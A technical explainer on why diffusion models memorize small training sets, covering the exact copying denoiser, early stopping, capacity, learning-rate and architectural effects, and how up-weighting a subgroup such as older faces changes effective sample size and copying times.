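Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives the best answer:

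$$D^*(x,s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2s^2}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2s^2}}$$

A fully fitted diffusion model's denoised prediction is an average of the training images, weighted by their closeness to the noisy input. One can compute this average directly from the training set, without a network.

If the training set consists of two numbers, −1 and +1, the formula simplifies to $D^*(x,s)=\tanh(x/s^2)$, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. At $x=0.3$ and $s=1$, the weights are 0.65 for +1 and 0.35 for −1, and the denoiser returns 0.29. At $s=0.2$, the weight of +1 is about 3.3 million times that of −1, and the denoiser returns almost exactly 1.

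In a common variant of sampling that adds no fresh noise, a step from $s$ to a lower noise level $s'$ moves the point towards the denoiser's output, to $D^*+\frac{s'}{s}(x-D^*)$. Starting from $x=0.3$ at $s=1$, three steps end exactly on a training point:

| Noise level $s$ | Point $x$ | Denoiser output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

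*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as a positive feedback loop. The closer the point comes to one training image, the larger that image's weight becomes, and the more strongly the next step pulls the point towards it. The loop works the same way for images with thousands of pixels.

### Why the loss favours copying over the truth

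Suppose the two training points came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best denoiser for that distribution is $x/(1+s^2)$. At high noise it nearly agrees with the copying denoiser. For example, at $x=5$ and $s=5$ it returns 0.19 and the copying denoiser returns 0.20. At low noise they differ widely. At $x=0.3$ and $s=0.2$, the best denoiser returns 0.29 and the copying denoiser returns 1.

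At $s=0.2$, the true denoiser has an average squared error of 0.038 on noisy versions of the two training points, while the copying denoiser's error is almost zero. On new points from the bell curve, the true denoiser's error is still 0.038, but the copying denoiser's is about 0.4. The training loss includes only the error on the training points, so training favours the copying denoiser.

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that this happens in general. It analyzes the score, the gradient of the log probability density, which is $(D(x,s)-x)/s^2$ in the notation above. The true score has a higher training loss than the copying score, which attains the minimum. The gap between their losses is the average squared difference between the two scores on noisy training data. For data that form well-separated clusters, this gap at low noise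 is at least proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the noise variance. It persists unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension.

A classifier can fit its training labels perfectly and still label new images well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Generative models have no equivalent, as Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues point out in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026).

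Trained diffusion models still often produce new images, so they must stop short of the minimum of the training loss. Marion and Wu group the proposed reasons into the network's capacity, how it is optimised and the built-in biases of its architecture.

### Too little capacity

The formula for $D^*$ uses every training image, so a network that is too small to store the images cannot compute it. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* shows that a compact network can approximate the true score, but the network size needed to approximate the copying score grows with the number of training examples. Based on this result, the paper introduces a method that removes parts of a trained network, which reduces copying while maintaining image quality.

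*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) locates the transition in a simplified setting. The data come from $K$ bell-shaped clusters, and the model is not a neural network but a denoiser that assumes $M$ clusters and learns their centres. This denoiser can match the true clusters when $M=K$, and it can store every training example when $M=N$, the number of examples.

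They hypothesize that training leads to copying when storing $M$ of the $N$ examples gives a lower loss than the true denoiser. The excess loss from storing only $M$ examples is proportional to $1-M/N$, so it shrinks as the model grows and can store more examples, and it eventually drops below the excess loss of the true denoiser. In their experiments, at least half of the samples were copies once $M$ reached about four fifths of $N$, or 240 clusters for 300 examples. The theory predicted that the threshold would be proportional to $N$, but the factor of four fifths came from fitting the formula's weighting of the noise levels to the experiments.

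Limited capacity rarely stops a network from memorizing a small dataset. 300 greyscale images of 32×32 pixels contain about 307,000 numbers, and even a small image network has a million or more parameters. Shrinking the network further can prevent copying, but the images lose detail. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained simple networks on 1,000 CelebA faces. A network with hidden layers of 1,000 units reproduced the training faces. Networks with 500 and 100 units produced new faces, which were less detailed the smaller the layers were.

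### Training that stops early

The time a network takes to reach the copying denoiser is a better explanation for networks with ample capacity. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured this time on CelebA faces reduced to 32×32 greyscale pixels, with training sets of 128 to 32,768 images. Their network was a U-Net, a convolutional design that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, with about 4 million parameters. They trained it without data augmentation, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum on batches of up to 512 images. At 40 points during training they generated 10,000 images, computed FID against unseen faces, and counted copies with the nearest-neighbour ratio.

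FID fell to its lowest level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later, at a point proportional to the size of the training set (about 300 steps per image). With 1,024 training images, the network had an FID of 35.1 and produced no copies at 190,000 steps. By 1.62 million steps, 47.2 percent of its images were copies.

The losses followed the same pattern. At a fixed low noise level, the losses on training images and unseen images fell together, then separated at a time proportional to the number of training images, somewhat before the first copies appeared. With 32,768 training images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps.

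Networks trained on more images start copying later, and repetition alone does not explain this. At a fixed batch size, a network processes each image of a small dataset more often. To remove this difference, the group trained on 128 to 512 images and used the whole dataset in every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had processed each image equally often. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images.

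They also varied the width of the network, giving it between 1 and 16 million parameters. Doubling the width roughly halved both the time to good quality and the time to copying. The dataset size at which the two times coincide stayed about the same, so within this range a smaller network did not make a smaller dataset workable. The main experiments did not use Adam, the optimiser most diffusion models use. In a test on artificial data, Adam reached both stages in far fewer steps, and the time to copying still grew linearly with the size of the dataset.

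### Why the two times differ

To explain these times, the same group analysed a model simple enough to solve, a random-features network:

$$s_A(x)=\frac{A}{\sqrt p}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{Wx}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $x$ has $d$ dimensions, $W$ is a fixed random matrix, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and $p$ is the number of features. Training adjusts only the matrix $A$. The data come from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

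The loss is quadratic in $A$, so gradient descent reduces the error separately along each eigenvector of a matrix $U$, which holds the average products of pairs of features over the noisy training data. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error after training time $\tau$ has shrunk by the factor

$$e^{-2\Delta\lambda\tau d/p}$$

where $\Delta$ is the variance of the added noise. The network learns directions with large eigenvalues first.

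If $p$ is much larger than $n$ and $n$ is much larger than $d$, the eigenvalues that matter form two groups. About $d$ of them are of order $p/d$. Putting $\lambda=p/d$ into the formula shows that the network learns the corresponding directions in a time that does not depend on $p$, $d$ or $n$. Training and test loss fall together during this phase. About $n$ other eigenvalues are of order $p/n$, which gives a learning time proportional to $n/d$. Their directions encode the particular sample, so as the network fits them, the training loss keeps falling but the test loss rises. The remaining directions affect neither loss.

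Between the two times, the network's distance from the true score plateaus. In simulations, the height of this plateau was proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so a smaller sample leaves a larger error even when early stopping avoids overfitting.

The analysis assumes many more examples than dimensions, so it does not strictly cover 300 images of 1,024 pixels each. The experiments with 128 to 512 faces are better evidence for datasets of that size.

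### The same law in other data

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that the training time at which copying begins grows linearly with the size of the training set, and they showed this in more kinds of data. They trained networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. With 16,384 images, the network reached an FID of 5.4 with no copies if they stopped training when copying began. They found the same linear growth in a text diffusion model trained on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages of 256 characters each, one of the few results in this area that does not depend on images.

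This explanation applies to a broad class of kernel methods, which are simplified models of neural networks. At low noise, the copying score differs from the true score most sharply in a small region around each training example. With $n$ examples, each region holds only $1/n$ of the noisy training data, so it has little effect on the loss, and the time needed to learn the copying score there grows at least in proportion to $n$.

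In another experiment, two models were trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from the same starting noise. Their images were nearly identical until copying began, and then each model's images became more like its own training set. What the models learned before that point therefore depended on the distribution of faces and hardly at all on the particular sample.

Models can learn the same thing without learning everything, as their experiment with an artificial grammar shows. The grammar uses three levels of rules to produce 262,144 different strings of eight symbols. According to earlier theory, a network needs about 4,096 example strings to learn all the rules. When trained on 16,384 strings, the model produced valid new strings well before it began to copy. When trained on 256, it produced valid strings only by copying its training examples.

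The group also trained a model on 1,024 examples from a deeper, five-level grammar, which needs roughly 10,000. The model learned the lower levels, which govern neighbouring symbols, but not the deepest ones, which link symbols across the whole string. Its output was locally correct but globally wrong until it started to reproduce training strings. If images behave similarly, a model trained on a few hundred faces might draw convincing skin and eyes before it can combine them into a convincing face.

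### Large learning rates

A large learning rate can also keep a network away from the copying denoiser. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately a parabola with curvature $c$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta c$, so if $\eta c$ exceeds 2, every step overshoots and lands further away. Training with a large learning rate can therefore settle only in flat minima.

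At low noise, the copying denoiser is steep between training points. In the example with −1 and +1, its slope at zero is $1/s^2$, which is 25 at $s=0.2$ and 10,000 at $s=0.01$. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) proves, for one-dimensional data and two-layer networks, that a close fit to such a steep function requires a sharp minimum of the training loss. If the noise is low enough and the learning rate exceeds a threshold proportional to the noise variance, training cannot settle arbitrarily close to the copying solution.

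Their small experiments support the argument. They trained a diffusion model on ten points in two dimensions, and with a learning rate of 0.05 its samples clustered around the training points. With a rate of 2, the samples spread out and resembled a bell curve fitted to the ten points. This avoids copying, but the samples would be poor if the true distribution had a more complicated shape, and they say that larger rates are not guaranteed to improve the samples. Marion and Wu note that the argument describes where training can end, not what the network learns on the way. We can therefore infer little from it about a model whose training stops early.

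### Built-in preferences of the architecture

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser under two restrictions common in convolutional networks: each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels, and the same calculation applies everywhere in the image. The solution is again a weighted average of training data, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how closely the patch around it resembles patches from the training set. Different parts of a generated image can therefore follow different training images, producing a mosaic of patches.

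They illustrate this with a training set of one black and one white image. Without the restrictions, the best denoiser generates only those two images. If each pixel depends only on a 3×3 patch, it generates a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Nearly all of these are new, but they are not samples from a distribution of plain black and plain white images. The restrictions improve fidelity only if real images can also be rearranged in this way.

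The theory is surprisingly accurate for real images. Its patch size at each noise level was first set to match trained networks. Starting from the same noise as the networks, it then predicted their output with a median $r^2$, the share of variation that the prediction explains, of 0.94 to 0.96 on four standard datasets for the best-matching type of network. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the median dropped to 0.77, while the unrestricted copying denoiser reached only 0.48.

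The theory also reproduces errors such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the image can develop into legs independently.

It is less clear that the architecture itself causes this reliance on nearby pixels. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* reports that this reliance can also arise from the statistics of the images. The most accurate predictions so far come from combining Kamb and Ganguli's formula with a filter computed from those statistics.

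Levine and Weiss argue that neither the data nor locality is enough to explain what a network generates. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and changed only small details. With three pooling layers, the stages that shrink the image, the network produced fairly realistic new faces. With four it mostly copied, and with two the faces were badly distorted. Using fewer channels made the faces blurry, although each pixel still depended on an equally large area. The comparison relies on looking at sample images, and some networks may have reached the copying stage sooner than others. Still, it suggests that with 1,000 examples, a network's default settings can determine whether it copies.

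### The window for a few hundred examples

The times that Bonnaire and colleagues measured can be used to estimate roughly how long a model can train on a small dataset before it starts copying. The table assumes that quality levels off after 100,000 steps and that copying starts after 300 steps per training image.

| Training images | Copying begins after | Time left after quality levels off |
|---|---|---|
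| 128 | 38,000 steps | none |
| 300 | 90,000 steps | none |
| 1,024 | 307,000 steps | 207,000 steps |
| 32,768 | 9.8 million steps | 9.7 million steps |

With about 333 training images, the network begins to copy at the same time as it finishes improving. With fewer, it begins to copy before it has finished improving, so the images it generates are either unfinished or partly copied, depending on when training stops. This figure applies to small greyscale faces and one type of network, and it could be very different for other data. More complicated images would probably need more examples.

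By the same estimate of 300 steps per image, a model trained on 100 million images would need 30 billion steps to start copying at scale, although images that occur many times in the dataset may be an exception. Marion and Wu therefore consider it largely settled why large models do not copy.

With a few hundred images, tracking the loss on held-out images can help decide when to stop training, because this loss starts to rise before copies appear. However, setting aside 50 of 300 images would move the estimated start of copying from 90,000 steps to 75,000, since fewer images are left for training. Gegenfurtner and colleagues instead intervene after training, randomly perturbing the model's parameters in directions that keep the loss low. In their experiments, this reduced copying while preserving the model's ability to generalise.

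## Theory: what a larger weight on a subgroup changes

The theory of copying treats every training image alike, but a dataset often contains a subgroup that matters more than its size suggests. In the example of 1,000 face photographs, someone who wants half of the output to show people over seventy can up-weight the 100 photographs of them, either by multiplying their terms in the training loss by 9 or by picking each one nine times as often as each of the others when filling a training batch. Both methods give the same average gradient as a dataset with nine copies of each older face.

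The general technique is importance weighting. Suppose the data come from a distribution $p$, but the quantity of interest is an average over a target distribution $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[f(x)]=\int f(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

so an average over $p$ with the weights $q/p$ equals an average over $q$. The weight $q/p$ is the density ratio. If the target is half older and half younger faces, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for an older face and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a younger one. The first is nine times the second, hence the weight of 9. When nobody has labelled the groups, one has to estimate the ratio, for example with a classifier.

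The weights correct only the balance between the groups. If the 100 older faces all came from one village, up-weighting them would make half of the generated faces look like people from that village.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make estimates less precise. Let $y_i$ be some measurement on image $i$, such as its brightness, with variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted mean $\sum w_i y_i/\sum w_i$ has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, and an ordinary mean of $n$ measurements has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective sample size:

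$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to analysing gravitational-wave data, traces the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, to Kish in 1965. For 900 younger faces with weight 1 and 100 older faces with weight 9, the weights sum to 1,800 and their squares to 9,000, so $n_{\text{eff}}=1{,}800^2/9{,}000=360$. The weighted photographs estimate the average brightness in a balanced population about as precisely as 360 photographs drawn from that population would.

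The older faces all have the same weight, which cancels out of any average over them alone. Their average brightness is therefore exactly as uncertain as it was before weighting, with 100 measurements, and the figure of 360 does not apply to it. The weighted dataset also contains 100 different older people, whereas a real balanced sample of 360 people would contain about 180.

The formula also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the measurement. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows where the derivation uses this assumption, and *balance* (2023), which describes software for correcting biased surveys, calls weights that satisfy it "haphazard". Subgroup weights are chosen deliberately, so they can be related to the measurement. If both groups had the same average brightness but the variance were four times as large among older faces, the correct figure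 would be about 243 instead of 360. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the formula rests on so many assumptions that it is hardly a reasonable approximation. The formula is best used as a warning that a weighting scheme is losing precision.

### Weights in the copying denoiser

A fully fitted diffusion model returns an average of its training images, weighted by their closeness to the noisy input. The derivation in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) gives each of the $n$ training images the same probability, $1/n$. If image $i$ instead has weight $v_i$ in the loss, its term gains the factor $v_i$, and the same calculation gives

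$$D^*(x,s)=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2s^2}\,x_i}{\sum_j v_j\,e^{-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2s^2}}$$

This is the exact denoiser for a distribution that consists only of the training images and gives image $i$ the probability $v_i/\sum_j v_j$. Following it accurately from pure noise to a clean image produces a sample from that distribution. The weights therefore raise the probability of each older face from 1/1,000 to 9/1,800, or 1/200, and lower that of each younger face to 1/1,800.

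| Weight on older faces | Older share of output | Effective sample size | Probability of each older photograph | Different older photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 25% | 800 | 1/400 | 100 |
| 9 | 50% | 360 | 1/200 | 100 |
| 27 | 75% | 176 | 1/133 | 100 |
| 81 | 90% | 123 | 1/111 | 100 |

The weights thus change each group's share of the output but add nothing new to it. They can even make the copying more damaging. In 1,000 images from the unweighted model, about 63 of the 100 older people would appear at least once. With a weight of 9, about 99 would, each roughly five times on average.

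In the example with two training points, −1 and +1, giving +1 nine times the weight of −1 changes the denoiser to $\tanh(x/s^2+\tfrac12\ln 9)$. For a sample at $x=-0.3$ and a noise level of 1, the output is 0.66, compared with −0.29 without weights, so the weight pulls the sample towards +1. At a noise level of 0.2, the output is −1.00 with or without the weight. The weight therefore influences which training point the process moves towards while the noise is high. Once the sample is close to a training point, the weight no longer matters and the process ends on an exact copy of that point.

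### Why weights fade in classifiers

Weights change the best possible denoiser, but their effect on classifiers often fades during training. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10 and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights made no discernible difference. On average, 82 percent of the 17 models with different weights agreed on the label of a test image, while models with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78 percent of the time.

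The same result held for text, with a pretrained language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. The effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes over the training data to settle. People usually train such a model for three or four passes, so the weights may still matter in practice.

In a replication, Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, used weights from 128:1 to 1:128 on the same cats and dogs and found that the models converged after about 230 passes. When Vo removed most of the images of one class, up to a ratio of 16:1, the networks favoured the larger class. Weighting the smaller class more heavily did not help, as Byrd and Lipton had also found.

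Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved why this happens for linear classifiers whose classes are separable, meaning that the classifier can label every training example correctly. A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a classifier has one training example at −1 with weight 1 and one of the other class at +1 with weight 9. It computes the score $\theta(x-b)$ and assigns everything above the boundary $b$ to the second class. With the exponential loss, training minimizes

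$$e^{-\theta(1+b)}+9\,e^{-\theta(1-b)}$$

For a given $\theta$, the best boundary is $b=-\ln 9/(2\theta)$. At $\theta=2$ the boundary is at −0.55, closer to the example with the smaller weight. But the loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows, so training keeps increasing $\theta$. At $\theta=20$ the boundary is at −0.055, and as $\theta$ grows further it approaches the midpoint, where it would have been without weights. This happens slowly, since the theorem's bound on the distance from the final classifier shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps.

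If the classes overlap, no classifier can label every example correctly, so $\theta$ stays finite in the directions where they overlap and the weights shift the boundary permanently. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) also limits $\theta$, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit $\theta$ and did not restore any of the effect. Vo confirmed both findings on balanced data, but on imbalanced data the penalty did not restore the effect either, and the reason is unclear.

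Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the loss function. The exponential loss, and the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, shrink exponentially as the score improves, so a constant factor of 9 soon becomes negligible. If the loss instead shrinks like one divided by the score, the best boundary in the two-point example is at −0.5 for every $\theta$, so the weight keeps its effect. In their experiments on two image datasets, weighting worked better with such a loss, raising test accuracy by up to 9 percent.

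The weighted denoiser has almost the same formula as the classifier. Its output changes sign at $x=-\tfrac12\ln 9\cdot s^2$, so $1/s^2$ corresponds to $\theta$. Training drives $\theta$ towards infinity, but a diffusion model has to work at every noise level and starts each image at the highest one, where $1/s^2$ is smallest. At that level the noisy versions of different training images overlap, like overlapping classes, and no denoiser can recover all of them correctly. The weights determine how the denoiser compromises between them, however long training lasts.

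### Weights early in training

Even in classifiers, weights can change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare digits by step 150, but began to tell the rare digits apart only around step 183. With weights inversely proportional to the number of images, it improved on all four digits together, and its progress was balanced by step 70.

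They explain this with a simplified model in which the network learns each distinction in a time inversely proportional to a singular value of the matrix of labels. The singular values for the common digits are about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times larger than those for the rare ones, which is the square root of the imbalance. Weights proportional to one over the square root of the class size cancel this difference, so the model learns all distinctions at about the same speed. The final solution is the same with or without weights. Training a diffusion model on a small dataset has to stop before the model copies the data, so the order of learning may matter as much as the final solution.

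### When the majority helps the minority

Up-weighting the older faces also reduces the influence of the younger ones. Whether this is good depends on how similar the groups are, and a simple estimate shows the trade-off. Suppose we want the average of some feature among older people, using 100 measurements from older faces and 900 from younger ones. Both groups have a variance of 1, and their true averages differ by $\delta$. We pool all 1,000 measurements and give those from older faces a weight $w$. The bias of the pooled average is $9\delta/(w+9)$, and its mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance, is

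$$\text{MSE}(w)=\frac{w^2/100+0.09+81\,\delta^2}{(w+9)^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight, $w^*=1+900\,\delta^2$, and the error at that weight is $w^*/(100(w^*+9))$. Using the older faces alone gives an error of 0.0100.

| Difference $\delta$ | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at weight 1 | Error at weight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 |
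| 0.05 | 3.25 | 0.0027 | 0.0030 | 0.0034 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0053 | 0.0091 | 0.0053 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 0.0080 | 0.0334 | 0.0128 |
| 0.5 | 226 | 0.0096 | 0.2035 | 0.0653 |

If the groups differ by 0.05, pooling at the best weight reduces the error from 0.0100 to 0.0027, as if there were 377 older faces instead of 100. If they differ by 0.5, the best weight is about 226, so the younger faces count for almost nothing and pooling barely helps. The weight of 9, which balances the output, is close to the best only when the difference is about 0.1. When the difference is 0.5, this weight gives an error more than six times that from the older faces alone.

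The best weight depends on $\delta$, which can be estimated only roughly from the data. The standard error of the measured difference between the groups is about 0.105, so a true difference of 0.05 can't be distinguished from 0 or 0.2, and the best weight could be anywhere from 1 to 37. The best weight may also vary between features of a face, but each photograph has only one weight. For example, the shape of the ears may differ little between the groups and need a small weight, while wrinkles differ a lot and need a large one.

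*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes the same trade-off between bias and variance. Weighting by the full density ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target distribution, but the estimate is unstable when the sample is small. A common remedy is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which adds some bias but makes the estimate more stable. With a power of one half, the weight of 9 becomes 3 and the effective sample size rises from 360 to 800, but older faces then make up only a quarter of the total weight.

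The calculation also suggests why rebalancing helps in some studies and not in others. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a subgroup's share of the training data is crucial for performance on that subgroup in some cases and irrelevant in others. It predicts which case applies from how separable the subgroups are in the model's internal representation. The paper notes that estimates of separability from small samples are uncertain, and the same is true of estimates of $\delta$.

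### Why groups learn and copy at different times

The pooling calculation does not include training time, which determines whether a diffusion model copies its training examples. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* extends the random-features analysis of Bonnaire and colleagues to data with several classes. Each class $c$ is a bell-shaped cluster with its own centre, variance $\sigma_c^2$ and share $b_c$ of the data. The analysis gives the error on each class at every moment of training.

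The first result gives the point during image generation at which the model can infer the centre of a class. In data with $N$ dimensions, this happens once the fraction of the original signal left in the noisy image exceeds roughly $1/\sqrt{N b_c}$, ignoring constant factors, where $b_c$ is the class's share of the data. For 4,096 pixels, the threshold is about 1/45 for a class with half of the data, 1/20 for one with 10 percent and 1/6 for one with 1 percent. A rare class therefore emerges later in generation, when less noise remains. The paper treats this delay as minor at moderate imbalance and as important when the share is very small. A larger weight raises $b_c$, so it should make a rare class emerge earlier. This fits the two-point example, in which the weight acts only while the noise is high.

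The other results concern training time. For each class, the analysis finds the time at which the error on new examples is lowest, and the later time at which overfitting has pushed that error back up to its starting value. Simulations with 3,000 examples in 100 dimensions changed one property at a time:

- **Variance matters most.** When one class had twice the variance of the other, the model learned it much faster and also overfitted to it much faster.
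- **The position of the centre matters less.** The model learned a class sooner if its centre was closer to the origin.
- **Imbalance modifies this order and can reverse it.** With few enough examples of the high-variance class, the model learned the low-variance class first. With many examples of the high-variance class, it memorized the low-variance class first.

The model thus learns the scarcer class later and memorizes it sooner. Adjusting the class shares so that it learns both classes at the same time widens the gap between their memorization times, and closing that gap widens the gap between their learning times.

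In the same analysis, a large difference in variance between the classes shortens the period between learning and memorization for the dataset as a whole. The period shortens more when most of the data come from the low-variance class than when most come from the high-variance class.

To test the theory on real networks, the researchers used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They paired Sneaker, the class with the lowest variance, with each of the other nine classes and trained U-Net diffusion models on 8,000 images from each pair. Sneakers made up 25, 50 or 75 percent of the images, for 27 models in total. Each model trained for about 4 million steps. At 32 points during training, the researchers generated 500 images, sorted them into classes with a separate classifier, and counted copies with the nearest-neighbour ratio. They defined a class's memorization time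 as the point at which a third of its generated images were copies.

Eight of the nine partner classes, all but Trouser, reached that point before Sneaker, as the theory predicted. The gap tended to be larger for partners with a higher variance or a centre closer to the origin, and it generally shrank as the partner's share of the data grew. The pattern also held at cutoffs of a sixth and a twelfth. In a smaller test with 3,000 CIFAR images, a model copied cars, the class with the highest variance, before deer, the class with the lowest.

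This is good evidence that classes have different memorization times and that variance matters. It is weaker evidence for the trade-off, because the experiments with real images measured only when copying started, so the claim about learning speed depends on the simplified model. Also, the smallest class in the Fashion-MNIST experiments had 2,000 images, twenty times the number of older faces in the example.

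### Which examples a model copies first

*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) attributes differences in memorization within a dataset to how densely the training examples cover each region. The theory treats a trained model as a sum of bumps, one on each training example. The model can generate samples between examples whose bumps overlap, but at an isolated bump it can only return that example. If a neighbourhood contains a fraction $p_{\text{in}}$ of the distribution, the probability that none of $P$ training examples falls into it is $(1-p_{\text{in}})^P$.

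Suppose that each face has 0.5 percent of its own age group within a certain distance. For an older face, the probability that none of the 100 training examples from its group lies that close is about 61 percent. For a younger face, with 900 examples, it is about 1 percent. A larger weight makes the bumps on the older training faces taller but does not add bumps between them. In experiments on CIFAR-10, as the training set grew, copying disappeared first in dense regions and last in sparse ones, and more diverse classes were more prone to it. This agrees with the role of variance in the Fashion-MNIST experiments.

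Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found a different order of memorization. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar that can produce about 6.4 billion, and made some of its rules much more common than others. The models copied strings made of common parts first and unusual ones later, although every training string was unique. Before they copied whole strings, they produced the common parts too often, so stopping training at that stage would give bland output. The same effects appeared in diffusion models trained on images.

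The two studies suggest different answers about when a model will copy a rare subgroup. If copying depends on sparse coverage, the model will copy the older faces early, and if it depends on common features, the model will copy unusual older faces late. The studies may be measuring different things, since a face can have few close neighbours and still consist of common parts, but nobody has reconciled them. In either case, up-weighting is unlikely to reduce copying. It leaves the coverage as sparse as before and makes the features of older faces more common in training, which removes any protection their rarity gave. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also cite several studies in which models memorized duplicated examples sooner, and a weight of 9 has the same average effect as nine duplicates.

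### One stopping time for two groups

A diffusion model normally learns all classes in one training run, so they share one stopping time. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* concludes that this time may not suit every class. When training stops, the model may already be copying training examples from one class while still learning another.

A rough estimate shows how weights can widen the gap. In the face experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, copying began after about 300 steps per training image, and quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps. Favero and colleagues explained the first figure by each image's share of the loss, which is $1/n$ for $n$ training images. Without weights, the model would start to copy both older and younger faces after about 300,000 steps. If the same argument holds for weighted images, an older face with a weight of 9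 contributes 1/200 of the loss, as if the dataset had 200 images, and copying would start after about 60,000 steps. A younger face contributes 1/1,800, so copying would start after about 540,000 steps. On this estimate, up-weighting makes the model start copying older faces before image quality levels off, rather than well after.

Collecting more photographs of older faces would raise their share of the loss, as a larger weight does, but each new photograph would also add coverage and delay copying. In the simulations, a larger share meant more distinct examples, so the trade-off found there does not carry over directly to weights. A larger weight probably makes the model learn the subgroup sooner and also copy its photographs sooner.

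The paper suggests that giving more weight to the classes a model learns slowly may reduce the differences between classes, but leaves testing this to future work. Anyone who tries it should count copies separately for each group throughout training. If the groups need different stopping times and the model can generate each group on request, one can save two versions of the model and generate each group with the version that works better for it.

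## Experiments that vary the number of training examples

According to the theory, a diffusion model trained for long enough on a small dataset copies it, and more examples delay the copying. Researchers test this by training the same network on increasingly large subsets of a large image collection and recording what it generates after each run.

### Two networks on separate subsets

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping subsets of CelebA, with subset sizes rising in tenfold steps from 1 image to 100,000. The images were 80×80 pixels, and each network had 7.6 million parameters. The researchers first removed near-duplicates so that the two subsets in a pair would not contain almost the same photograph. After training, they gave both networks the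 same starting noise and compared the faces they generated.

When trained on up to 100 images, each network returned a face from its own training set. With 1,000, a generated face still resembled one training image but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the images in either training set. At that size, they also removed noise equally well from unseen faces and training faces at every noise level. With a smaller network and 32×32 pictures of bedrooms, 20,000 training images were enough for the outputs to match.

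The training set size at which the outputs converge also depends on when training stops. Favero and colleagues got matching faces from two sets of only 2,048 images, as long as they stopped training before the models began copying training images.

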